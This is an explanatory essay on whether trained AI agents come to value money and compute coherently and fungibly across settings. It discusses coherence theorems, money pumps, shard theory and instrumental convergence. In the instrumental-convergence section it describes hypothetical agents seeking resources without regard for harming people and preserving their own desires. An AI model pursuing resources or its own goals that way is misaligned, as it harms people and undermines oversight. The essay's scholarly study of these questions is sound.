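# Whether training produces agents with coherent, fungible valuations of resources

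## What would coherent and fungible valuation of resources look like?

A resource is something useful for many ends and limited in supply, such as money, computing power ("compute"), time, energy or access to an account. Researchers disagree about how a trained agent will come to value resources. Some expect a capable agent to be willing to trade one resource for another at the same rates in every setting. Others expect training to build responses specific to particular settings, such as a coding task, a shop or a chat. Such an agent might conserve compute while it writes code and ignore compute while it runs a shop. The answer affects whether people can use an agent's conduct in one job to predict what it will do with money and compute in the next.

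### Basic terms

The vocabulary comes mostly from economics and decision theory, the formal study of choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines preferences as subjective comparative evaluations, meaning that each one belongs to an agent and compares one item with another, as when Ana prefers tea to coffee.

Ana's preferences are complete if, for any two options, she either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Otherwise, they have a gap. For example, she may be unable to say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda, yet not consider them equally bad. If she were indifferent between two options, adding a small bonus to one would make her prefer it, but if she has a gap, she may still have no preference after the bonus is added. Gaps are common and often harmless. Someone who must pick one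 of five objects and knows which she likes best doesn't need to rank the other four.

Preferences are transitive if an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025), a study of language models' preferences, defines coherent preferences as those that are complete and transitive. "Coherent" has that meaning here unless a stronger one is stated.

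A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that U(x) > U(y) exactly when the agent prefers x to y. If Ana prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, their utilities could be 3, 2 and 1. Only the order matters so far, so 30, 20 and 1 would work equally well. Her choices between gambles restrict the numbers further. Suppose she is indifferent between getting coffee for certain and a fair coin flip between tea and milk. If she values a gamble at its expected utility, which is the average of its possible outcomes' utilities weighted by probability, then the utility of coffee must be exactly halfway between those of tea and milk. This is true of 3, 2 and 1 but not of 30, 20 and 1.

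An exchange rate is how much of one good an agent will give up for a unit of another, such as two apples for an orange. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay that makes the case for utility functions, describes an imaginary trader called Alice who values an orange at 2 apples, a plum at 0.5 and a strawberry at 0.1. She will swap four strawberries for a plum, but not forty strawberries for an orange and an apple, because that would trade 4 apples' worth of fruit for 3. If her rates vary, she can end up with less of every kind of fruit. In one example, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange, buys two oranges at 4 apples each, sells one orange for 2 apples and another for 3, and finishes with 5 apples and 1 orange. Making no trades would have left her with three more apples and the same number of oranges. Economists call her strategy dominated, because another available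 strategy is better in some respect she cares about and equal in the rest.

An agent can rank every bundle of goods without having an exchange rate between the goods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* defines a lexicographic preference as absolute priority for one good over another. An agent with this preference considers the second good only to break ties in the first, so no quantity of the second can make up for losing a single unit of the first.

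Instrumental value is the value a thing has as a means to something else. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether a person prefers a load of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to make a fire, a shelter or a sculpture. Most agents value most resources in this way.

An agent's valuation of a resource is fungible when each unit is worth the same to the agent whatever its source, label or setting. Abeler and Marklein write in *Fungibility, Labels, and Consumption* that, for money, this implies that the composition of a person's income does not affect what the person consumes.

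### How developers train an agent

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI agents as systems that can act in the world with limited human oversight. Many are language models that a developer has connected to tools such as a web browser or a payment account. Training such a model starts with pretraining, which adjusts a neural network's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting what comes next in an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. Next, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure assigns rewards, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely.

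Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, said on the podcast AXRP (2023) that most of a model's cognition comes from predictive pretraining, with a little reinforcement learning on top to direct it. The balance has shifted since then, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent capability gains to the stages after pretraining and to extra compute when models are used.

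None of these stages writes a utility function into the model. The reward is a number used by the training procedure, and it need not be something the agent wants. *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, gives the example of an agent rewarded for picking up rubbish. The reward strengthens the agent's routines for recognising rubbish, seeking it and putting it away. It takes experiments to find out what the agent then values and how widely those routines apply. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports that training on a small set of chats in which the model advised users about ethical dilemmas cut its rate of misconduct to zero in a test where it had to handle a dilemma itself by calling tools. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character Anthropic intends for its models, likewise warns that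 training even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects. Neither source is about money or compute, but they show that training can affect behaviour well beyond the setting in which it took place.

### Four claims that the debate often merges

To say that an agent "values resources coherently" may be to make any of these claims:

1. One ranking: the agent's choices fit a single ranking of outcomes.
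2. Stable rates: its exchange rates agree however someone measures them.
3. Fungibility: a unit of a resource is worth the same to it whatever the source, label or setting.
4. Action: these valuations drive what it does.

An agent can satisfy some of these and fail others. Gift money is the plainest example. A St. Louis Fed essay, *How Mental Accounting Shapes Our Financial Choices*, compares $20 received for a birthday with $20 earned at a part-time job. Many people spend the gift more easily. In *Mental Accounting and Consumer Choice*, Thaler (1985) describes two couples who received $300 from an airline that had lost the salmon they caught on a fishing trip. They spent $225 of it on a dinner, more than they had ever spent at a restaurant. Thaler thinks they would not have bought that dinner if each couple had instead received a yearly raise of $150, even though the raise would be worth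 more.

Behaviour like this can still fit one ranking. Suppose that Mara counts each gift dollar she holds as 1 and each wage dollar as 2, and counts a good dinner as 40. Her utility function is

U = 40d + g + 2w

where d is the number of dinners, g her gift dollars and w her wage dollars. A $30 dinner paid for with gift money leaves her 10 points up, so she goes. Paid for with wages it leaves her 20 points down, so she stays at home. Every combination of dinners and dollars gets exactly one number, and numbers cannot run in a circle, so her preferences are complete and transitive. Yet a wage dollar is worth twice as much to her as a gift dollar. She would regard two gift dollars for one wage dollar as an even trade, and her bank balance would fall by a dollar.

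An observer who records only "dinner for $30" will see Mara accept it once and refuse it once, and may conclude that she has no consistent ranking. Whether her choices look consistent depends on whether the observer includes the label when describing the options. Almost any behaviour fits some ranking if the options are described in enough detail, so a good fit is evidence of a consistent ranking only over the options as the researcher chose to describe them.

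A person can also fail to treat money as fungible in a way that leaves her worse off by her own standards. In Thaler's statement of the standard consumer problem, the consumer chooses quantities zᵢ at prices pᵢ to maximise U(z), subject to Σpᵢzᵢ ≤ I, where I is income. For every good the consumer buys, the solution satisfies ∂U/∂zᵢ = λpᵢ, where λ is the value of one more dollar. The same λ applies to every good because there is a single budget. Someone who keeps a food account and a fun account, and never moves money between them, is solving two smaller problems, each with its own λ. Whenever the two values of λ differ, she could move a dollar between the accounts and buy a combination of goods she prefers. Unlike Mara, she doesn't care about the labels themselves, so they only restrict what she can buy.

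Stable rates are a separate requirement. If Alice values an orange at 2 apples and a strawberry at a tenth of an apple, she should trade an orange for 20 strawberries. If she demands 30 when asked directly, her rate depends on whether the comparison goes through apples. People's rates often differ between buying and selling. Thaler notes that they generally ask more for an item they own than they would pay to acquire it. An agent could also answer every "A or B?" question consistently but name prices that do not match.

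The claim about action matters most for language models, because much of the evidence about them comes from asking them questions. Mazeika and colleagues distinguish stated preferences from revealed preferences, which a researcher infers from choices, and rely mainly on stated preferences. They show a model two short descriptions of the world, have it reply "A" or "B", and fit a utility function to thousands of these replies. This elicited utility summarises the model's answers. Finding out whether the model would spend a real budget according to the same utilities requires a separate test.

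Even if a single price explained all of an agent's spending, that would not show that the agent represents a price internally. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, a hospital administrator named Robert accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life saved and rejects every option above $600,000, and no available option falls in between. Prices of $510,000 and $590,000 both explain his choices, and he may never have thought of either.

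### Differences that are not failures of fungibility

An agent may treat two dollars, or two hours of compute, differently for reasons that are quite consistent with fungible valuation.

- Returns diminish. An agent with ten servers usually gains less from one more than an agent with a single server does. A fair test holds the total stock constant and changes only the label or the setting. Thaler's salary comparison does not hold the total constant, since the pay rise is worth more than the airline's cheque. Diminishing returns still cannot explain it, because they would make the richer couples readier to pay for an expensive dinner, and Thaler expects the opposite.
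- Moving the resource costs something. Cloud credits that expire on Friday, or that only one provider accepts, are worth less than cash to an agent that values both purely for what they buy.
- A rule earmarks the budget. An employee who will not buy groceries from the travel fund is obeying the employer. The rule explains behaviour only where it binds: a $50 food voucher does not restrict a household that already spends $400 a month on food, and if that household starts to eat better than an extra $50 in cash would have made it eat, the label is at work.
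- Someone has told the agent to care about something else. An agent with orders to finish by noon at any price will spend freely, and the same agent with orders to keep costs down will not. Its ends have changed, and the instrumental value of money has changed with them.
- Options come in lumps. Robert has $4 million left and cannot afford the programme that saves 15 lives for $5 million, so he pays $4 million to save 8. Looked at alone, the purchase seems to put a higher price on a life, but it was the best that the remaining money could buy.

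It can be hard to tell whether an agent is violating fungibility or taking a sensible precaution. Thaler describes a couple who had $15,000 in savings for a holiday home, earning 10%, and who borrowed $11,000 at 15% to buy a car. He counts this as a costly violation of fungibility. The couple feared that they would never pay back money taken from the home fund, whereas the bank would make them repay a loan. If they were right about themselves, using the fund risked depleting it for good, which the interest rates don't reflect, and keeping it separate was closer to a sensible precaution. An outsider couldn't tell which it was from the loan papers alone. The same ambiguity arises when an AI agent keeps a reserve of compute it never touches, and a researcher would have to test what the agent does once the reserve is safe to use.

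### What each view predicts

On the coherence view, an agent that is good at getting what it wants will behave as if it had consistent prices, because an agent without them wastes resources. In the worst case, it falls to a money pump, a series of trades that it finds individually acceptable but that leaves it with less than it started with. The agent need not value the resource for its own sake. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* gives the example of Robert, who wants to save lives and cares nothing for money. Each dollar he spends could have helped save lives elsewhere, and because money is fungible, this opportunity cost is the same for every dollar. If he pays $1,000,000 for a transplant that saves one life but turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three, he saves fewer lives than he could have. Similarly, suppose an agent can move compute credits freely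 between a coding task and a shop, and its only goal is its operator's profit. If one more credit would add $5 of profit in the coding task and $1 in the shop, the coherence view predicts that a capable agent will move credits to the coding task until the last credit is worth the same in both places. Renaming the credits or changing the order in which the agent meets the two jobs should make no difference.

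On the rival view, reinforcement strengthens whatever computation was active when the reward arrived. This produces a contextual heuristic, a learned response or value that operates only in settings like those in which it was reinforced. Shard theory, the best-known version of this view, calls these heuristics shards. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of a person who enjoys seeing a friend smile. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led up to it, and the person becomes more inclined to seek the friend's company when the friend is nearby. *Shard Theory*, an overview on the Alignment Forum, applies the same account to artificial networks. If training rewarded the agent with the compute credits for thrift in coding tasks and never made compute matter in a shop, the agent may count every credit when coding but leave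 credits unused in the shop, even where moving them would earn its operator more. It could be skilled at both jobs and still not value credits consistently across them. The view also predicts that the more closely a new setting resembles the coding tasks of its training, the more of the agent's thrift should reappear.

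## Why expect capable agents to value resources interchangeably?

The argument for the coherence view starts from the premise that an agent wastes resources when it values them at different rates in different situations. Almost any goal takes money, energy or time, so almost any agent would do better without this waste. If training, or the agent itself, tends to remove wasteful habits, a sufficiently capable agent should end up valuing each resource at the same rate in every situation.

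### From circular preferences to a single price

The simplest example of waste in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* involves pizza. A customer prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. He is about to get a slice of mushroom pizza and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. He then accepts two free swaps from the cook, first from pineapple to onion and then from onion to mushroom. He now has the slice he started with and one penny less. Any of the six possible rankings of the three toppings would have saved him the penny, so the example is a reason to have a ranking but doesn't favor a particular one.

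The penny can also stand for the time the customer spent passing slices back and forth. Nobody else gains that time, but he could have used it to get something he wanted. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro makes the same point in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) about someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person will drive in circles, using up time and energy without getting anywhere better.

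To get from a ranking to a price, the essay uses the example of Robert, a hospital administrator who wants only to save lives. If no single price per life could explain his choices, then he paid more for some lives than he refused to pay for others, and he could save more people for the same total by moving money from the expensive purchases to the cheaper ones he turned down. If he can't save more people by moving money this way, he is acting as if a life had one dollar price. In the essay's words, the opportunity cost "is the same for every dollar because money is fungible".

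Robert has a single total to maximise, but many agents care about several things. If he thought that saving one ten-year-old mattered as much as saving five seventy-year-olds, the number of lives saved would no longer measure his success, but he could still be wasteful. Suppose he gives up eight old people to save two children, and then twice gives up one child to save two old people. He has saved no more children, and four more old people have died. Alice, the fruit trader, made the same mistake when she sold oranges for fewer apples than she had given for them, and we don't need to know how much she likes oranges to see that she lost. When no set of exchange rates fits an agent's trades, some rearrangement of those trades would have left it with more of one good and no less of any other.

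The essay presents these examples as intuitive arguments rather than proofs. For choice under uncertainty, it relies on statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem.

### A money pump across two settings

An agent can repeat Alice's mistake across settings. Suppose an AI agent writes code in the morning and runs a shop in the afternoon, drawing on the same $100 and 10 GPU-hours for both (a GPU is the kind of chip that runs most AI models). It will pay up to $4 for a GPU-hour while coding, but will sell one for as little as $1 while running the shop. A trader sells it an hour for $4 in the morning and buys one back for $1 in the afternoon, which leaves the agent with $97 and the same 10 GPU-hours. If the trader does this every day, making $3 each time, the agent has $1 left after 33 days.

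The general condition is easy to state. Let b_c be the highest price at which the agent will buy a GPU-hour in setting c, and s_c the lowest price at which it will sell one there. A trader can make money whenever b_A > s_B for some pair of settings A and B. To rule this out, no buying price may exceed any selling price, and in that case there is at least one price p such that

b_c ≤ p ≤ s_c in every setting c.

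So an agent that no trader can exploit this way behaves as if a GPU-hour had a single price. If the agent also buys and sells at the same price within each setting, that price must be the same in every setting.

An agent can avoid money pumps by hardly trading at all. If it never pays more than $1 for an hour and never sells one for less than $4, the trader can't exploit it, but it will turn down hours at $2 even when each would add $3 to its profits. An agent can therefore avoid money pumps without using its resources well. *There are no coherence theorems* argues that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid them too.

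*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, a short proof published online in 2024, answers the common objection that nobody will keep making an AI agent such offers. The proof involves no traders. An agent moves through a series of states, each of its choices determines the next state, and it cares only about the last one. Suppose it can get from any state to any other but always stays where it is. Staying in state X is optimal only if X is at least as good as every other state. The same holds for each state, so the policy is optimal from every starting state only if the agent values all the states equally. More generally, if an agent sometimes ends in X when it could have reached Y, and sometimes ends in Y when it could have reached X, its choices can all be optimal only if it values X and Y equally.

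The same reasoning applies to the GPU-hours. When the agent buys an hour for $4, it chooses 11 hours and $96 over 10 hours and $100. When it then sells an hour for $1, it chooses 10 hours and $97 over 11 hours and $96. If both choices follow from one fixed valuation of its final holdings, then 10 hours and $97 must be at least as good as 10 hours and $100, which is false for any agent with a use for $3. The agent's trading partners may be strangers offering ordinary market prices.

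The proof depends on the agent caring only about the final state. If the agent could also value what happens along the way, any behaviour would fit some set of values. Describing the options in enough detail has the same effect. *What do people mean when they say that something will become more like a utility maximiser*, an online discussion, shows how easily this happens. It opens with a person who prefers to hold a red apple in odd hours and a green one in even hours, and who will pay for a swap every hour. One participant replied that ordinary life is much the same. People take the train to work in the morning and home in the evening, and the train operator isn't exploiting them, because they gain from each trip.

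The agent in the GPU example has no such defence. It bought an hour of computing, did nothing with it and sold it at a loss. The agent values GPU-hours only for what it can do with them, so it is hard to believe that it enjoyed owning one for a while. This makes resources a better test of coherence than pizza toppings or apples. If an agent wants more of a resource, other things being equal, throwing some away counts against its coherence, whatever its other tastes are.

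### Dividing a fixed stock

An agent that never trades with anyone still has to decide where to use what it has. Let f_c(x_c) be the value it gets from using x_c units of a resource in setting c, and let X be its total stock. It wants to maximise

Σ f_c(x_c) subject to Σ x_c = X.

The solution has the same form as in Thaler's consumer problem:

f_c′(x_c) = λ

in every setting where it uses the resource, where f_c′ is the marginal value, or the value of one more unit. A setting where even the first unit is worth less than λ gets nothing. When returns diminish in every setting, an allocation that meets these conditions is the best one. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a paper by Omohundro, calls this the resource balance principle, and a firm that moves capital between its divisions until all of them earn the same return on the last dollar is following it.

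Suppose an agent has 100 GPU-hours to divide between two settings, A and B, with f_A = 10√x and f_B = 20√x. The marginal values are 5/√x in A and 10/√x in B. They are equal when B gets four times as many hours as A, so the best split is 20 hours for A and 80 for B.

| Hours in A / B | Marginal value in A | Marginal value in B | Total value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 / 80 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 223.6 | none |
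| 25 / 75 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 223.2 | 0.2% |
| 50 / 50 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 212.1 | 5% |
| 80 / 20 | 0.56 | 2.24 | 178.9 | 20% |

The agent that values GPU-hours fungibly uses four times as many in B as in A, and at that split the last hour is worth the same to it in both settings. Someone who saw only the amounts might mistakenly think that it cared about compute in one setting and not in the other. An even split looks more consistent but loses about 5% of the value.

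The table also shows that larger inconsistencies waste more. The agent loses 5% when an hour is worth twice as much at the margin in B as in A, and 20% when it is worth four times as much, but only 0.2% when the gap is 15%. On these numbers, anything that selects for performance should remove large inconsistencies fairly reliably but could leave small ones in place for a long time. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* also allows for small inconsistencies. An agent whose choices are only approximately optimal can choose inconsistently between two outcomes as long as they are worth nearly, though not necessarily exactly, the same to it.

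With two resources, the exchange rate between them must also be the same in every job. Suppose the agent has both GPU-hours and hours of a human reviewer's time, and at the margin a reviewer's hour is worth 2 GPU-hours in coding and 6 in the shop. The agent can then move one reviewer's hour from coding to the shop and 4 GPU-hours from the shop to coding. Both jobs go better, because coding gets 4 GPU-hours for a reviewer's hour that was worth 2 there, and the shop loses only 4 for one that is worth 6. Such swaps remain available until the two rates are equal.

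### Why almost any goal makes resources valuable

The argument so far applies to agents that have a use for the resource, and Omohundro (2008) argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that nearly all agents do. His example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Space, time, matter and usable energy would all help it play more or better chess, so it would try to get them. The same would be true if it had a different goal. Unless its goals included concern for people, it would have no reason to avoid harming them to get these resources.

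In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some means are useful for so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Resources are one of his examples. Even an agent with a modest goal can have a use for large amounts of them. An agent that only had to make 32 paperclips could use spare resources to check the count again and again, as long as it had no other use for them that it valued more. Bostrom adds that an agent may not find it worthwhile to get more resources if it can't easily acquire them or turn them into something useful, or if its rivals already hold everything within reach.

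*Instrumental Divergence*, by Gallow, disputes the claim that random goals would favour resources. Gallow uses decision theory to work out what an agent would tend to choose if its basic desires were picked at random. Gallow finds that the agent would have some general tendencies, for example to leave less to chance and to preserve its desires, but that the odds of it choosing to acquire resources are no better than even. Critics reply that the models leave out how having resources now helps an agent pursue its goals later, which is what makes resources useful. That reply seems right for money and compute, which are useful only for later choices. It has less force for an agent that cares only about its current task, since such an agent may have no later choices to prepare for.

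An agent can want resources without valuing them fungibly. A chess robot could want both electricity and processors and still trade them at different rates in different rooms. But resources link decisions that otherwise have little to do with each other. In a real-time strategy game, a player can build or lose almost any unit, given time, and little carries over from one battle to the next except a few resource counts. A player who wastes no resources in one battle has the most freedom in the others. Similarly, when an AI agent both runs a shop and writes code, how it stocks the shelves doesn't affect the code, but the dollars and GPU-hours it uses in the shop are not available for the code. This gives an agent pursuing a distant goal through many separate jobs a reason to keep its rates consistent across all of them. Coherence over resources may therefore be a more natural source of goal-directed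 behaviour than coherence over outcomes in general, since an agent can be coherent over outcomes while valuing some odd sequence of its own movements.

### What would remove the waste

An agent can lose out for years because of its inconsistencies and still not change. The coherence view therefore depends on some process that corrects them, and its defenders have proposed several.

Competition is the most familiar reason to expect this. Omohundro points out that rivals in a market have an incentive to find an agent's irrational habits and take money from it, and that competing species similarly exploit each other's weaknesses. Over time this pushes the survivors towards rational behaviour, but only where others exploit their weaknesses. Omohundro expects an AI that can examine and rewrite itself to go further, because it can look for weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet and remove every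 one that doesn't take too many resources to fix.

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists the conditions for such self-correction. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, which may be hard if its preferences are spread across many parts of a network. The likely loss must be large enough to be worth its attention. It must respond to the loss by becoming more consistent, rather than by deciding that the trades and the loss were acceptable. And it must be able to change its own preferences. AI Impacts concludes that there is some pressure towards coherence, but it may often be too weak to matter. Bostrom makes a similar point about inconsistent beliefs. An agent that doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker, or that simply refuses to bet, loses little by having some inconsistent beliefs and saves the effort of removing them.

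If the correction does happen, AI Impacts expects it to be modest. An agent that is indifferent to trading anywhere from 10 to 15 blue balls for a red one will probably settle on about 12, and is much less likely to develop a taste for something unrelated. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, an online supplement to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns that when an AI reflects on itself, small accidents in its thinking could lead some idiosyncratic preference to win out over all the others. The two predictions differ about what the agent will end up valuing, but under either one its preferences could become less divided.

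Training could correct inconsistent valuations even if the agent never reflects on them. Suppose a developer rewards an agent for its total profit from coding and the shop. An agent that splits its GPU-hours evenly scores 212 and one that splits them 20 to 80 scores 224, so training will tend to strengthen whatever led to the better split. Harder and longer tasks should add to this pressure. *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* argues that an agent can reach a distant target in a large and surprising world only if it keeps turning back towards that target whatever gets in its way. Such an agent would have to manage its money and compute across many kinds of work, and valuing them very differently from one kind to another would keep slowing its progress.

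This mechanism works only if training lets resources move between settings and rewards the combined result. If the developer trains an agent on coding with one budget and on shopkeeping with another, and scores each job separately, the agent can earn full marks in both without comparing the value of a GPU-hour in one with its value in the other.

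## How much do the coherence arguments establish about trained agents?

The coherence view relies on a claim in Arbital's online explainer *Coherence theorems* that an agent must be following dominated strategies if no consistent ranking fits its behaviour. The implications for a trained agent's use of money and compute depend on what the theorems prove, whether the agent prefers to avoid the losses from such strategies, how an observer describes its options, and whether training ever penalises its inconsistencies.

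### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem proves

The best-known theorem in this area comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory. It concerns preferences between lotteries, where pA + (1 − p)C means a chance p of getting A and otherwise C. Write A ≻ B if the agent prefers A to B, and A ≽ B if it either prefers A or is indifferent. The theorem has four axioms:

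- Completeness: for all A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Independence: if A ≻ B, then pA + (1 − p)C ≻ pB + (1 − p)C for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if A ≻ B ≻ C, then there are probabilities p and q, strictly between 0 and 1, such that pA + (1 − p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1 − q)C.

If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The converse also holds, so an agent that violates any of the axioms isn't an expected utility maximiser. The theorem doesn't involve trades or losses, and it gives no reason why an agent should satisfy the axioms.

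The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that none of the theorems AI researchers cite shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. Wald's complete class theorem comes closest. It shows that a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every possible circumstance a positive probability. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive. A commenter objected that coherence theorems obviously exist even if their assumptions are disputed, just as Arrow's impossibility theorem is still an impossibility theorem if its assumptions are disputed. That seems a fair complaint about the title, but the assumptions still need support.

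Defenders support the axioms with money-pump arguments. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives one for each axiom, and some are much stronger than others. Circular preferences are the hardest to defend. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) argue in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* that thinking ahead doesn't protect agents like the pizza customer from earlier, who prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom and mushroom to onion.

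Suppose he has an onion slice and knows that the cook will make up to three offers, stopping as soon as he accepts one. The offers, in order, are to keep the onion slice for a penny, to swap it for pineapple, and to swap it for mushroom. He would accept the third offer, since he prefers mushroom to onion. Refusing the second would therefore leave him with mushroom, so he would accept the pineapple, which he prefers. Refusing the first would then leave him with pineapple, and he would rather pay a penny to keep the onion. So he pays for a slice that he could have kept for nothing by refusing all three offers.

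The argument for continuity is weaker. Gustafsson describes a person who prefers two candy bars to one but won't accept any risk of sudden death to get the second. Such a person will pay a fixed amount to remove a risk of death, however small the risk. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, points out that this payment isn't a guaranteed loss, and doubts that advanced AI would necessarily avoid making it. An agent that gives one good absolute priority over another can violate continuity in the same way, and it has no exchange rate between the two. Money pumps therefore don't show that every pair of resources must have an exchange rate.

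### Completeness and preferential gaps

The game theorist Robert Aumann thought completeness was perhaps the most questionable of the axioms. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026), which quotes his remark, replaces the agent's single utility function with a family of them. Such models are usually read as saying that the agent prefers one option to another only if every function in the family ranks it higher.

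In Thornley's example, someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. They prefer the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone, but still have no preference between the egg plus a dollar and the album. No single utility function fits these preferences. If having no preference meant assigning equal utility, the egg would have the same utility as the album both with and without the dollar, so the person couldn't prefer the egg with the dollar.

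Suppose the person starts with A+. A dealer offers the album in exchange for the egg and the dollar, and the person accepts, having no objection to the swap. The dealer then offers the egg alone for the album, and the person accepts again. The person has gone from A+ to B to A and is a dollar poorer.

Thornley proposes a rule that prevents this: never choose an option worse than one you have already turned down. The person gave up A+ for B, so they may not accept A, and they keep the album. This doesn't go against any preference, because the person never preferred A to B. Thornley argues that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can reason backwards from the last one. Any option the rule forbids is worse than one the agent has turned down. If every outcome the rule allowed were worse than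 a forbidden one, transitivity would make them all worse than the option the agent turned down, and an agent with foresight would not have turned it down.

Some critics replied that the rule effectively gives the agent complete preferences, since after giving up A+ for B it acts just like an agent that prefers B to A. But the gaps in its preferences close only as it turns down more options, which may take a very long time or never finish. Thornley accepts that developers who simply tried to build the most powerful agent possible might well get something close to an expected utility maximiser. Thornley's objection is to the narrower claim that an agent which starts out with gaps will probably lose them because they make it exploitable.

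Gustafsson agrees that the dealer's two offers don't force anyone to lose money, but constructs a sequence of offers that is meant to. It relies on a principle of caution, which says that a person shouldn't turn down an option if doing so might leave them with something worse and can't leave them with anything they prefer. Suppose the person has the egg and has no preference between it and the album, and a dollar or two either way wouldn't change that. The dealer will make up to four offers, stopping as soon as the person accepts one.

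| Offer | Result of accepting | Possible results of refusing | Cautious choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Egg, less $1 | Egg, less $2; or album | Accept |
| 2 | Egg, less $2 | Album | Either |
| 3 | Album | Egg; or album, less $1 | Accept |
| 4 | Album, less $1 | Egg | Either |

A cautious person reasons backward from the last offer. At offer 4 they might choose either option. Refusing offer 3 therefore risks leaving them with the album less a dollar and can't lead to anything preferable to the album, so they would accept it. That makes offer 2 a choice between the egg less $2 and the album, and again they might choose either. Refusing offer 1 therefore risks losing $2 instead of $1 and can't lead to anything they would prefer. So they pay a dollar at the start to keep the egg, which they could have kept for free by refusing every offer.

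Someone who follows Thornley's rule doesn't have to pay. After refusing the album at offer 3, they can't accept the album less a dollar at offer 4, so they can safely refuse every offer and keep the egg. Gustafsson considers a similar policy, sticking to a plan unless you come to prefer departing from it. He concedes that this policy would block the pump if rationality required it, but he doesn't think rationality does. By offer 4 the chance to get the album for free has gone, and he thinks only the options still open should matter. Even if he is right that rationality doesn't require the rule, a trained agent that reliably follows it will keep its dollar.

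Opinion remains divided. In *Small amendment arguments*, Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) conclude that arguments built on cases like A+, A and B need not reveal any problem for rational choice. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to model how an AI behaves, but he does not develop the case for this.

When the goods are resources, a gap in an agent's preferences can be a range of prices. Suppose an agent prefers to buy an hour of a human reviewer's time if the price is below $20 and to sell one if the price is above $50, and has no preference in between. It buys an hour for $45 during a coding task and later sells one for $25 while running a shop. Neither trade goes against its preferences, but together they leave it with the same number of hours and $20 less. Thornley's rule would prevent the second trade if the agent remembered the first.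 Using a single fixed price would prevent the loss without requiring memory. The coherence arguments therefore still have some force for agents that do their jobs in separate sessions, because Thornley's rule is harder for them to follow.

Developers may also train models to choose where people have no preference. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that the people who supply preference data for aligning AI systems generally have to pick one option and can't call the options incomparable. A model trained on such data may learn to pick as well, but this wouldn't prove that it prefers the option it picks, since the owner of the egg would also pick something if forced. The small-bonus test described earlier could show whether the model's preferences still have a gap.

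### Money as a measuring stick

A money pump harms an agent only if the agent wants the money. Coherence arguments generally assume that more money is better and that amounts of it add up, then use what the agent will pay to work out how it ranks everything else. If a pizza customer pays for a series of trades that leaves him with the slice he started with, either no utility function over toppings fits him or he doesn't mind having less money. We conclude that his preferences over toppings are incoherent only because we assume he wants the money.

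Coherence arguments assume that an agent cares about the resources it loses in a bad series of trades. This assumption is harmless when the question is about the agent's preferences over pizza, but it is a serious problem when the question is how the agent values money or compute. Suppose training has made an agent careful with compute in coding tasks but indifferent to it in a shop. A trader who buys its compute cheaply in the shop takes nothing the agent cares about there. To call this a loss, we have to assume that the agent cares about compute in both places, which is what the coherence arguments were supposed to show.

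The usual reason for assuming that an agent values resources is instrumental convergence, since most goals give an agent a use for money and energy. This argument is informal, and it replaces that assumption with another, that the agent's goals extend across settings. An agent with such goals that wastes compute on one task has less to use elsewhere, but the waste may not matter to an agent whose goals end with that task.

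Even an agent with far-reaching goals won't pursue every resource that would serve them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the claim that something would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue it. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. This example doesn't count against fungibility, since someone can refuse to rob a bank and still value every dollar the same.

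### When are two goods the same good?

Coherence is also compatible with any behaviour if we are free to choose the utility function. AI Impacts credits the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah with the point that, whatever an agent does, some utility function ranks that exact history above all others. Bales shows how to construct one by giving positive utility to each action the agent takes and none to anything else, which makes the agent a perfect maximiser.

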